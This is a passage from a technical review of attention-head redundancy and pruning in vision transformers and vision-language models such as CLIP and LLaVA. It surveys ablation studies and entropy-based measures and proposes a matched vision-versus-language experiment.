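Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, went further and tested whether a layer needs attention at all. They deleted one attention step, one MLP or one whole block at a time from trained ViT models, without retraining, and let the residual stream carry the tokens forward. Deleting an attention step is equivalent to zeroing all its heads (12 in ViT-Base and 16 in ViT-Large). Apart from the first block, they could delete any single component without a large loss of accuracy.

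They then deleted several components at random, always keeping the first block, and repeated this 25 times for each number of deletions. Accuracy fell gradually, and it fell faster in smaller models and in models pretrained on more images. Models pretrained on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images, tolerated fewer deletions than those trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the extra data may lead a model to use more of its capacity.

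Their other measurements help explain why the late layers tolerate ablation. The patch tokens change little there, while the CLS token changes quickly, so the late layers seem mainly to collect information for the final answer. Removing all attention between patches in the last few blocks, leaving only attention to and from the CLS token, barely changed accuracy, but the same restriction in the first blocks reduced it severely. Yun and Ro's results are consistent with this, since the layers that lost most in their tests were also early ones.

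Deleting attention steps hurt the ViT models more than deleting the same number of MLPs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues contrast this with language transformers, where earlier work and their own experiments suggested that deleting MLPs does more harm. Both results compare attention with MLPs within one kind of model. They don't show that a vision head is harder to spare than a language head, because the difference may lie in the MLPs.

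### Removing heads throughout a model

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, removed heads from all layers together in four transformers that process video without text, each with 24 layers of 16 heads. In each of 3,000 trials per model, they mean-ablated a random quarter of the 384 heads. They then trained a new linear classifier on the model's output and measured how far accuracy fell, $D(S)$, with the set of heads $S$ missing. The importance of head $h$ is the average fall over $\mathcal{T}_h$, the ablated sets that included it:

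$$\text{importance of } h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_h|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal{T}_h} D(S)$$

Each head was removed in about 750 trials, each time with 95 others. The score therefore reflects a head's value in a damaged model, where its duplicates may also be gone. Tests that remove one head at a time can't capture this. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an expert who was shown a tool of that kind at first concluded that only three heads mattered for a certain image. This conclusion was misleading because the tool ignored dependence between heads.

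Yang and colleagues could remove roughly the least important half of the heads in V-JEPA, one of the four models, and accuracy on four tasks stayed largely unchanged. Removing the most important quarter lowered accuracy by 19 to 34 points, depending on the task. They had ranked the heads on only one task, action recognition, so the same heads evidently matter for several tasks.

In all four models, removing the least important quarter of heads raised accuracy on the action task by 3.9 to 12.9 points. Some of this gain is probably a selection effect, because the ranking and the accuracy figures come from the same 280 test videos. On a second task, recognising objects, removing the same heads changed accuracy by between −5.2 and +0.8 points.

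The ranking also failed to identify the heads whose removal did the most damage. Ablating the quarter of V-JEPA's heads that attend over the shortest distances in the image lowered performance by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for the quarter ranked most important. Yang and colleagues attribute this to local heads working together across layers, each passing information a short distance.

They then gave the ablated local heads fixed attention maps, the same for every video, but let them read values from the current video. This recovered 56% of the loss. Much of what these heads do therefore doesn't require input-dependent attention, even though the model relies heavily on their output. A test for sample-independent attention maps could wrongly mark such heads as dispensable.

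### Keeping a fixed number of heads and retraining the rest

In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels on a very large set of images. They used a small version with 72 heads (ViT-S) and a base version with 144 (ViT-B).

To look for similar heads, they recorded the largest attention weight from the CLS token to any patch, for each head on each of 50,000 images. They then correlated these values between heads and clustered the heads. With two clusters, most heads in the first eight layers of ViT-S were in one and most later heads were in the other, though a few late heads resembled much earlier ones. The measure captures how concentrated a head's attention is, not which patches receive it, so heads in the same cluster can attend to different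 patches and aren't necessarily duplicates.

Their pruning method, SAPER, selects heads by a separate route. It gives each head a score $r_h$ and learns the scores during training. A smooth function turns the scores into weights $p_h$ between 0 and 1 that always add up to $k$, the number of heads to keep:

$$p_h = F\!\left(\frac{b-r_h}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sum_h p_h = k$$

Here $F$ is an S-shaped curve (the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution), $b$ is a threshold chosen so that the weights have the required sum, and $\alpha$ is a negative number. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each weight approaches 0 or 1. SAPER then keeps the $k$ heads with the highest scores and continues training. SAPER fixes the number of heads in advance, whereas Voita and colleagues' penalty controlled it only indirectly.

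In the ImageNet experiments, Książek and colleagues froze the heads and trained the rest of the network, because changing the heads usually did harm. They tried both fine-tuning on the correct image labels and distillation, which trained the pruned model to reproduce the original model's internal states.

| Share of heads removed | ViT-S: heads kept | ViT-S accuracy, distilled / fine-tuned | ViT-B: heads kept | ViT-B accuracy, distilled / fine-tuned |
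|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 80.7% | 144 | 84.1% |
| 67% | 24 | 78.0% / 74.8% | 48 | 82.0% / 79.7% |
| 83% | 12 | 71.8% / 68.2% | 24 | 80.6% / 74.8% |
| 92% | 6 | 68.9% / 60.3% | 12 | 77.5% / 64.3% |
| 96% | – | – | 6 | 73.0% / 58.8% |

With distillation, removing two-thirds of the heads lowered each model's score by less than 3 points. Removing 83% lowered the larger model's score by 3.6 points and the smaller one's by 8.9. The remaining heads couldn't change, so they can't have learned the deleted heads' roles, whereas those in Voita and colleagues' experiments could have. But the MLPs could still adapt, so the results show only that a small set of the original heads is enough for a retrained network.

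Książek and colleagues argue that broad pretraining creates this kind of redundancy, since a general-purpose model keeps many features that a given task doesn't need. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their models tolerated fewer deletions after pretraining on more images. The two findings may be compatible, though, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues deleted layers at random without retraining, while SAPER learned which heads a particular task didn't need.

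### Heads that overlap and heads that interfere

A head may also be removable because it makes the model worse. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, sort relations between heads into expertise, collaboration, redundancy and interference. They studied the image encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, without further training. In their terms, redundant heads attend to similar regions, and interfering heads attend to background that has little to do with the object.

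The test for redundancy compared pictures of the model's attention before and after ablation. Removing the redundant heads left the pictures almost unchanged, while removing the same number of random heads visibly distorted them. This supports the claim that the heads' attention overlaps, but the pictures don't show whether their outputs overlap too.

The evidence for interference is more direct. Lu and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on backgrounds that may not match, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. They report accuracy on average and on the worst combination of bird and background.

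| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Worst combination | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Random heads removed | 49.9% | 76.2% |
| Interfering heads removed | 60.1% | 83.3% |

Removing random heads made little difference, so the gain came from the choice of which heads to remove. The gain also depends on the task, because a head that responds to water misleads a bird classifier but would help a landscape classifier. Lu and colleagues also illustrate all four relations in DeiT and Swin models, but only with examples, which don't show how common each relation is in those models.

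### Making heads pay for the information they pass on

The experiments so far started from models in which using a head cost nothing. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a ViT-Tiny with 36 heads and charged each head for the information it sent. He trained it on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. A small network after each head turns its update $\Delta$ into a random code $z$, and a second network rebuilds the update from that code. The training loss adds a penalty for every code:

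$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} + \beta\sum \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid\Delta)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr)\right]$$

The sum runs over all heads and patches. If a head's code is drawn from the same standard distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ whatever the input, its penalty is zero. The penalty grows as the code depends more on the input, at a rate set by $\beta$.

At $\beta = 10$, the highest penalty, only one head transmitted a measurable amount of information. Four did at $\beta = 4$, fourteen at $\beta = 1$ and all 36 at $\beta = 0.01$. The one head still transmitting at $\beta = 10$ seemed to detect repetition. When Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in an image, the head's message shifted further with each increase from 4 to 16 to 64 copies. Models trained from three different random starting points all developed such a head.

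With the same architecture, the number of active heads thus depended on the penalty on communication. Training can produce anything from one informative head to 36, so the number of heads in a design is a poor guide to how many a task requires. The 35 inactive heads would not necessarily be redundant in an ordinary ViT, however, because accuracy rose as the model communicated more.

Murphy's unmodified ViT-Tiny classified 78.2% of the images correctly, and one trained without attention reached 69.2%, so all 36 heads together added only 9 points on this dataset. If pruning and retraining brought the accuracy down to 76%, the loss of 2.2 points would be about a quarter of what attention contributed.

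### Equal percentages are not equal tests

Many vision transformers have fewer heads per layer than the language models in the classic studies. Keeping only one of a layer's $H$ heads removes $(H-1)/H$ of them, so the same experiment removes a smaller percentage of heads when $H$ is smaller. Removing the same percentage also leaves fewer heads in a layer that started with fewer.

| Model | Heads per layer | Share removed if one head per layer remains | Average heads left per layer if 75% go |
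|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 3 | 67% | 0.75 |
| ViT-S | 6 | 83% | 1.5 |
| BERT-base, ViT-Base | 12 | 92% | 3 |
| Michel and colleagues' translation model | 16 | 94% | 4 |

If one head per layer were enough in every one of these models, the translation model would still look much more redundant than DeiT-Tiny when measured by the largest share of heads that can be removed. Tests on single heads have a similar bias, because one head is a third of a layer's heads in DeiT-Tiny and a sixteenth in the translation model.

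Yun and Ro's two versions of DeiT-Tiny show this effect. Going from three heads to six reduced the average loss from removing one head from 0.68 to 0.22 points, which suggests more redundancy. But it raised the average loss from keeping only one head from 1.69 to 2.10 points, which suggests less. Both versions used the same kind of data and the same task, so the number of heads alone can reverse a conclusion about which model is more redundant. ViT-Base and BERT-base are the fairest existing pair to compare, because both have 12 layers of 12 heads.

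### Retraining, ablation method, pretraining and size

Retraining can change the result of pruning as much as the choice of model does. When Książek and colleagues kept 12 of ViT-B's 144 heads, the pruned model reached 77.5% with distillation but only 64.3% with fine-tuning. Comparing SAPER with Voita and colleagues' pruned translators would therefore mix the effect of retraining with any difference between images and language. Yang and colleagues kept the less important half of V-JEPA's heads and restored part of the lost accuracy by training only the MLPs on the original pretraining task.

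The ablation methods also differ. Yun and Ro set head outputs to zero, as Michel and colleagues did, while Yang and colleagues replaced them with their mean. Many vision transformers contain large constant activations that act as biases, so zeroing a head may do damage unrelated to the image. Yang and colleagues also retrained the final classifier after every ablation, which tests whether the information is still present. The language experiments without retraining test whether the original model can still use that information.

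Size and pretraining affect redundancy even among vision models. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments, larger models tolerated more deletions, while models with more pretraining data tolerated fewer. Vision and language models usually differ in both size and pretraining. For example, DeiT-Tiny learned from labelled photographs, while BERT learned by filling in missing words in a large body of text. A difference in redundancy between them could come from the kind of training data, the amount of it or the training task, and comparing two finished models can't separate these causes.

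### One label or many outputs

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so ablation can change its scores without changing the answer, as it can for a language model on a multiple-choice test. Ablation is more likely to change the output when a model generates text, because the model has to choose many words. Michel and colleagues could remove twice as large a share of heads from a BERT classifier as from a translation model, which is consistent with this difference, though the two models also differ in other ways.

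*Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation* (2026) tests three kinds of vision transformer by removing connections between tokens in the same way in each. With 75% of the connections removed, performance fell by 2% when CLIP matched images with texts and by 7% in classification. It worsened by 274% in a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps.

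These figures aren't on the same scale. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so the diffusion figure must come from a score without that limit. The experiment also removes some connections within heads, rather than whole heads, so it doesn't directly measure how many heads each model could lose. Even so, differences this large make it unsafe to generalise from classifiers to all vision transformers.

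The paper hypothesizes that the diffusion model suffers because errors build up over 250 successive steps. If so, an image generator may resemble a language model writing a long text more than it resembles an image classifier, and the important distinction would be between producing a single answer and producing a long chain of outputs.

### A method that has been tried on both

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, came closest to testing both kinds of model in one way. They asked how much the heads in a layer overlap in what they look for. Leaving out bias terms and scaling, head $h$ decides how strongly a token with state $x$ reads from a token with state $y$ by computing the left-hand score below. Cordonnier and colleagues replaced it with the right-hand one:

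$$x\,W_Q^h\,(W_K^h)^{\top}y^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad x\,\tilde{W}_Q\,\mathrm{diag}(m_h)\,\tilde{W}_K^{\top}\,y^{\top}$$

All heads now share the matrices $\tilde{W}_Q$ and $\tilde{W}_K$, and each head has only its own list of weights $m_h$, which sets how much it uses each shared column. An ordinary layer with 12 heads of width 64 is a special case with 768 shared columns, in which each head gives weight 1 to its own 64 columns and 0 to the rest. If heads attend to similar features, the layer needs fewer shared columns.

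They used a mathematical decomposition to convert trained models to this form, then reduced the number of shared columns. DeiT-B is a vision transformer with the same width as BERT-base. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Shared columns | DeiT-B, ImageNet accuracy | BERT-base, average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| 768 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| 384 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
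| 256 | 80.7 | 81.7 |

With a third of the columns, DeiT-B lost 1.0 point of ImageNet accuracy and BERT lost 1.3 points of GLUE score. But Cordonnier and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again after compressing it and didn't retrain DeiT-B. When they tested BERT without the second fine-tuning, on three GLUE tasks, it kept its performance down to 512 columns and began to lose some below that. So DeiT-B's heads may overlap somewhat more than BERT's, although the two scores aren't directly comparable.

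A translation model and a three-layer vision transformer, both trained from scratch in the shared form, performed almost as well with a quarter of the usual columns.

The differences among language models were larger. With 384 columns, the score of ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, dropped from 85.3 to 77.9, while BERT's dropped by only 0.5. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that sharing weights across layers forces the heads to differ more from one another. A design choice like this can evidently matter more than whether a model processes text or images.

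The method keeps every head, each with its own value and output matrices, so it measures how much the heads' attention patterns overlap, not how many heads could be removed. No published study appears to have removed heads from matched vision and language models using the same protocol.

### How a matched experiment could work

ViT-Base and BERT-base would be suitable models to compare. Both have 144 heads of width 64, attend in both directions and can classify inputs using a CLS token. Both can be trained to predict hidden patches or words. Experimenters could train several copies of each from different random initializations, and vary the amount of pretraining data to see how much of any difference in redundancy it explains. They would test both models on classification with the same number of classes, and then on predicting many hidden patches or words, to separate the effect of the input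 from that of the output.

Researchers could rank the heads by random joint ablation, as Yang and colleagues did, and choose which to remove using different data from the final test. For each number of removed heads, they would compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size. Running each comparison with both zero and mean ablation would show how much of the damage comes from the replacement value.

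Raw accuracy losses would still be misleading if one task needed attention less than the other. Let $a(S)$ be the accuracy after ablating a set of heads $S$. A fairer measure is the share of attention's contribution that survives:

$$R(S) = \frac{a(S) - a(\text{all heads})}{a(\text{none}) - a(\text{all heads})}$$

$R$ is 1 if the ablation does not reduce performance and 0 if the model performs no better than it does with every head ablated. If the model is retrained after the ablation, the lower reference point should be a model trained without attention, like Murphy's, because the MLPs may learn to do part of the task without attention.

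The experimenters would run the main comparison without retraining. They could then repeat it with the same amount of retraining for both models, first with the remaining heads frozen and then with them free to change. The difference between the two retraining runs would show how far the remaining heads can learn to compensate for the deleted ones. To find duplicates, they could replace one head's output with a linear function of another's and check whether performance holds, which is a stricter test than comparing attention maps. If the two models had similar values of $R$ for classification but not for predicting hidden patches and words, the gap would depend on what the model has to produce, and a comparison of classifiers alone would have missed it.

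## What changes when a model handles both images and text?

Vision-language models have an image encoder and a part that handles text, and redundancy in one is weak evidence of redundancy in the other. In image encoders, about 5% of the heads can carry enough information to classify images as well as the full model does. In language models that take images as input, small groups of heads locate objects or influence particular kinds of words. But the experiments behind these findings mostly left the other heads running, so they don't show that a model could do without those heads.

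### Two designs and two sets of heads

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a single vector, and training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. CLIP can then classify an image $x$ without further training by comparing its vector $f(x)$ with the text vector $t_c$ of each class name:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \, \cos\bigl(f(x),\, t_c\bigr)$$

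Image and text meet only in this comparison, so no head attends to both.

LLaVA passes the image through an encoder taken from CLIP, and a small network converts the encoder's patch vectors into tokens for a language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each image becomes 576 tokens, which join the words of the question in one sequence. The image encoder has 384 attention heads and the language model has 1,024.

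A head in the image encoder processes the image without access to the question. It can be removed if the model answers equally well from the image tokens produced without it. A head in the language model may ignore the image and still be needed for grammar or for recalling facts. Engineers can also replace the encoder without changing the language model, for example with a CLIP encoder fine-tuned to resist adversarial images.

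A result from CLIP may not carry over to LLaVA, even when both use the same image encoder. CLIP classifies an image from the final CLS token, whereas LLaVA's language model takes the patch tokens as input. A late head that contributes nothing to the CLS token could still change the patch tokens.

### What the heads of image encoders write

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, measured how varied each head's output is. They passed 80,000 ImageNet images through ViT-Large versions of several models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary ViT, and computed the principal components of each head's output, the directions along which it varies most. The first component accounted for about half of the variance in early layers but only about 10% in late layers, where more components were needed to describe the outputs. A second estimate,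 which allows for curved shapes, gave far fewer dimensions for the late layers, so their outputs seem to lie on curved surfaces with few dimensions.

A low-dimensional head output takes fewer numbers to describe, but that doesn't make the head removable. In the earlier cat example, each ear detector writes along only one direction, and the classifier still fails if both are missing.

The early heads varied along nearly the same directions on every dataset, while only a few late heads stood out on each dataset. For example, one late head in OpenCLIP, whose output matched descriptions of numbers, responded strongly to both handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers.

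Basile and colleagues then tested how few heads were needed for classification. They ranked the heads, added up the contributions of the top 5% (about 19 heads) and set those of all other heads and MLPs to zero. The table shows OpenCLIP's accuracy when they ranked the heads by how well each one classified labelled images on its own. The last column shows its accuracy when they kept all the heads and learned a weight for each.

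| Dataset | Full model | Top 5% of heads | Random 5% | All heads, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 54% | 85% | 25% | 97% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41% | 53% | 24% | 70% |
| DTD (textures) | 63% | 59% | 29% | 69% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 74% | 71% | 27% | 76% |
| Average of ten datasets | 70% | 73% | 33% | 84% |

Ranking the heads without labels, by how closely their output correlated with the model's full output, gave an average of 71%. On digits, the selected heads did much better than the full model, presumably because the other components added signals unrelated to digits. Basile and colleagues call a component "task-irrelevant" if switching it off has no effect and "noise" if switching it off improves performance. Both categories depend on the task, as interference did in Lu and colleagues' experiment on birds.

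As in Gandelsman and colleagues' ablations of CLIP, the selected heads still received inputs computed by the full network, so the result doesn't show that 19 heads could produce the answer without the rest.

### Reweighting parts of heads

ResiDual, the method that Basile and colleagues built on these findings, adjusts individual components of a head's output instead of keeping or dropping the whole head. Let $U$ be the output, $\mu$ its average over ImageNet and $\Phi$ the matrix that expresses it in terms of its principal components:

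$$U' = \Phi^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(U-\mu)$$

The method subtracts the average $\mu$, multiplies each component by a learned weight in $\lambda$ and converts the result back. It does the same for the MLPs, then sums the results. Subtracting $\mu$ removes the constant part of each output, so the weights act only on what varies between images.

| Method, OpenCLIP | Trained weights | Average accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
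|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 70% | 41% |
| Reweight components of the final output | 768 | 84% | 64% |
| Linear transformation of the final output | 590,000 | 91% | 75% |
| ResiDual, main components of heads only | 13,200 | 91% | 85% |
| ResiDual, all heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 92% | 86% |

Every method except the first was trained on each dataset, so the fair comparison for ResiDual is with the linear transformation. Their average scores are nearly equal, but ResiDual uses far fewer weights and does much better on house numbers. Basile and colleagues suggest that the final output lacks some of the features this task needs. Signals from different heads can mix or cancel when the model adds them up, and ResiDual adjusts them before that happens.

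The heads-only version omits the heads' weaker components and performs almost as well as the full version. So part of a head's output can be unnecessary for a task even when the head itself is useful. Because the weights are learned separately for each dataset, this result doesn't identify components that are unnecessary for every task.

### Heads that influence particular words

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in language models that specialise in a concept. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final state with a vector for that token. These vectors form a dictionary that can also describe a head's output. To find heads for colours, for example, the method keeps only the vectors for colour words and tests how well they reproduce each head's output over many inputs.

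It builds the reproduction one word at a time. At step $t$, it chooses the word $p_t$ whose vector best matches the part of the output not yet explained, $R_t$, across all inputs together:

$$p_t = \arg\max_j \bigl\lVert D_j R_t^{\top}\bigr\rVert_1, \qquad R_t = H - W_tD_{S_t}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of words chosen so far, and $W_t$ holds the coefficients with which they best fit $H$. After about 50 steps, the head's score is the share of its variance that the chosen words explain. For LLaVA, the method averages the head's outputs over each image's tokens.

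Basile and colleagues tested the highest-scoring heads by multiplying each head's output by −1. This is harsher than zero ablation because it subtracts each head's contribution twice rather than once. They compared the results with those for ten random sets of other heads from the same layers.

In Mistral-7B, which handles only text, reversing 8 heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect.

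In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Basile and colleagues reversed 16 or 32 heads, about 1.6% or 3.1% of those in the language model. Reversing 32 selected heads severely reduced accuracy on all six image-classification datasets, while reversing random heads had much less effect or none. Reversing 16 gave similar results except on textures, where accuracy fell only slightly. They take this as a hint that more heads are redundant for that task. Heads selected for reading digits also mattered for recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

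Reversing 16 heads removed nearly all words for colours, sentiments or quantities from captions, depending on which heads were reversed, but the captions kept more than 80% of their original score for similarity to human captions. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by 5 increased the number of such words by more than 60%.

These results show specialisation more clearly than redundancy. A randomly chosen head that seems unimportant for digits may matter for colours. The intervention also changed the heads' outputs at both image and text tokens, so it doesn't show whether a digit head helps the model recognise digits in the image or produce the words for them.

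### Cross-attention and self-attention

Some models, such as BLIP, use separate cross-attention layers to let text tokens attend to the image, much as a translation model's decoder attends to the source sentence. The keys and values in these layers come only from image patches, so a cross-attention head must attend to the image. LLaVA instead uses ordinary self-attention over the combined sequence of image and text tokens, so a head can attend to words alone.

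Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared heads in the two designs with activation patching. They asked the model a two-choice question about an image, such as whether it shows a puppy or a goat. They then replaced the puppy picture with a similar one of a goat, restored one head's activation from the puppy run and measured how far the scores $\ell$ moved back towards the original answer:

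$$\text{effect} = \bigl(\ell_{\mathrm{correct}} - \ell_{\mathrm{wrong}}\bigr)_{\mathrm{patched}} - \bigl(\ell_{\mathrm{correct}} - \ell_{\mathrm{wrong}}\bigr)_{\mathrm{altered}}$$

They also ran the test with altered text and an unchanged image. They called a head universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above average on all three datasets.

Of BLIP's three universal cross-attention heads, one attended to the object named in the text, another usually attended away from that object, and the third reduced attention to outliers. Outliers are uninformative patches that attract a lot of attention in other heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, all seven heads that were universal for both altered images and altered text reduced attention to outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads connect words to objects in the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do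 not.

That conclusion is too broad for LLaVA. The team also found 12 heads that were universal only for altered images, but assigned roles only to the seven that mattered for both. Patching also doesn't measure redundancy directly, because two duplicate heads could each help restore the answer even if the model needed only one.

### Heads that locate the relevant part of an image

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found self-attention heads in LLaVA that connect phrases to objects. They took 1,000 pairs of images and phrases and recorded how the last token of each phrase attended to the image. They kept the heads whose average total attention to the image met a threshold, which was 24% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each pair, they then selected the ten of these heads whose attention formed the most compact clusters of image patches,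 and ranked heads by how often they were selected.

Combining the attention maps of the top three heads was enough to draw a box around the object. On RefCOCO, a standard test of this task, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5 with this method, compared with 87.0 for Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to produce boxes. The method worked in ten models. Neither of the two highest-ranked heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B is among the universal heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues list for the same model, so the two methods evidently measure different things.

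Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, used a similar idea to make models faster. Their method, ProViP, discards image tokens that seem irrelevant to the question. Earlier methods ranked the tokens by their attention averaged over all heads in a layer. Ma and colleagues argue that only a few heads locate the relevant tokens and that the others add redundancy or noise to the ranking. They score head $h$ by the variance of its attention over the image tokens, summed over the important words $T$ in the question:

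$$C_h = \sum_{i\in T}\mathrm{Var}_j\bigl(A_h[i,j]\bigr)$$

Suppose a word gives the image a total attention of $s$, spread evenly over $m$ of its $N$ tokens. The variance is then

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The score is therefore high for heads that attend strongly to a few image tokens, whether or not those tokens are relevant. A head that puts all its image attention on one meaningless patch scores about ten times as high as one that spreads the same amount over ten patches showing the object. Heads that spread attention away from outliers tend to score low, even though Golovanevsky and colleagues found that such heads affect the answer.

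Ma and colleagues cut the image from 576 tokens to 16 at layer 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using the six highest-scoring heads in a layer instead of all 32 improved the F1 score by 13.7 points on POPE, which tests whether a model correctly identifies which objects are present. The advantage mostly disappeared in deeper layers, so their method, ProViP, uses the six heads for its early cut and all heads for a later one.

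Another stage of ProViP, which discards tokens before they reach the language model, was switched off to isolate the effect of choosing heads. The table gives average performance on seven tests as a percentage of the original model's.

| Image tokens left after early / later cut | Early cut uses all heads | Early cut uses six heads |
|---|---|---|
| 219 / 60 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 73 / 20 | 96.5% | 97.4% |
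| 36 / 10 | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| 18 / 5 | 83.9% | 89.2% |

Choosing heads made no difference when many tokens remained but added 5.3 points when very few did. The full method kept 95.9% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance with 64 tokens and ran 1.62 times as fast. It also outperformed most competing methods on LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but those comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing heads. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with six random heads.

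"Noise" here means that a head's attention map is a poor guide to which image tokens to keep. ProViP doesn't remove any heads, so its results don't show that these noisy heads' outputs are useless.

### How many visual heads are there?

The most direct count comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SparseMM*. They asked models to read text in 1,000 images with known word positions. Whenever the model wrote a word, they checked whether each head attended most strongly to the image tokens showing that word. A match counted for more if the word covered fewer tokens, since a head is less likely to attend to a small region by chance.

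In the three models Wang and colleagues tested, fewer than 5% of the heads scored highly. Masking the top 5% reduced performance on text-reading tasks much more than masking the same number of random heads, and masking the next 5% did less additional damage. The high-scoring heads were similar on other datasets of text in images but differed more when the models had to identify objects. The researchers attribute this to the larger and less precise boxes around objects, but the models may also use different heads for different tasks.

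Other studies define important heads differently, so their counts aren't estimates of the same number.

| Study | What makes a head count | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Its strongest attention falls on the word being read | Under 5% of all heads |
| Kang and colleagues | It often attends to one compact region of the image | Three are enough to locate an object |
| Ma and colleagues | Its attention over image tokens varies most | Six per layer, fixed in advance |
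| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Restoring it helps recover the answer after the image changes | 19 of 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B |

The number of heads that attend strongly to the image can also change within a single answer. *See What You Are Told* (2025) finds that more heads do so at words related to what the image shows. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) finds that few heads attend to the images in worked examples, but the attention maps behind this claim come from one randomly selected prompt.

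### Are the other heads redundant?

These counts don't show that the other 95% of heads are redundant. Kang and colleagues read the object's position from three attention maps, but those maps depended on everything the earlier layers had computed. Wang and colleagues showed that masking a small random set of heads does limited damage, but a model might not tolerate losing all its non-visual heads at once.

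Another experiment by Wang and colleagues tests the inference more closely. While a language model writes an answer, its heads read stored keys and values for earlier tokens. To save memory, they let each head keep only the 32 most recent tokens and divided the remaining storage among the heads, part of it equally and part according to their visual scores. The table shows accuracy on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, with storage for an average of 256 tokens per head.

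| Share of remaining storage divided equally | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.7% | 14.5% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 51.9% | 81.2% |
| 100% | 46.0% | 45.1% | 77.5% |

Giving visual heads more storage helped all three models. But when the heads with the lowest visual scores could read little beyond the most recent tokens, the Mistral-based model lost most of its accuracy, so at least some of those heads must have been doing something the task required. The other two models lost very little, so their low-scoring heads seem to need few earlier tokens for this task. Those heads still processed recent tokens, however, so the result doesn't show that they could be removed.

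The other heads may also do work that tests with images don't measure. Wang and colleagues describe them as specialised for text, but all their benchmarks include images. Basile and colleagues found the country heads in Mistral-7B, a language model that doesn't process images. If such heads remain when engineers adapt the model to images, a visual score could miss them. Removing them could then make the model worse at answering questions about countries without affecting its ability to read a sign.

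Two ablations could separate these possibilities. Researchers could first stop the low-scoring heads from attending to image tokens while still letting them attend to words. If performance on image tasks did not drop, the model would not need those heads to read the image directly. Researchers could then ablate the same heads completely and test the model on image tasks and text-only tasks. A loss only on the text-only tasks would mean the heads were redundant for vision but still needed for language.

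## Can entropy reveal heads that ignore the image or add only noise?

Entropy can identify heads whose attention or output barely changes from one image to the next, but only when it is calculated across many images. The more common measure is how widely a head spreads its attention within one image, and this can be high or low whether or not the head responds to the image. Finding noisy heads also requires labels, because a head's output can vary a lot without helping with a particular task. Nobody seems to have checked whether the entropy of individual heads' outputs predicts the effect of ablating them.

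### Attention entropy within one image

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the result of a random draw is. The weights in a row $a$ of an attention map are positive and sum to one, so one can treat them as the probabilities of drawing each token:

$$H(a) = -\sum_{j} a(j)\log_2 a(j)$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 if a token attends to only one token and $\log_2 N$ if it attends equally to all $N$. For ViT-Base, which has 197 tokens, the maximum is 7.6 bits.

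*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) gives each head a single entropy score by averaging the entropy over all query patches and dividing by the largest possible value. A score of 0 means fully concentrated attention, and 1 means fully even attention. The paper also measures how far away a head attends, because a head can attend only to nearby patches and still divide its attention evenly among them.

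*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* uses another version, which groups patches by their distance from the reading patch and takes the entropy over the groups. A head that reads equally from its eight immediate neighbours has a row entropy of 3 bits but a distance entropy of 0, since all eight are in the same group. The paper's tool also plots a head's entropy over all images. One head had low entropy on every image, and on the image displayed, each patch in that head attended only to itself.

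A plot like this can't show in general that a head ignores the image, because a head can attend to a different patch in every image while its entropy stays the same.

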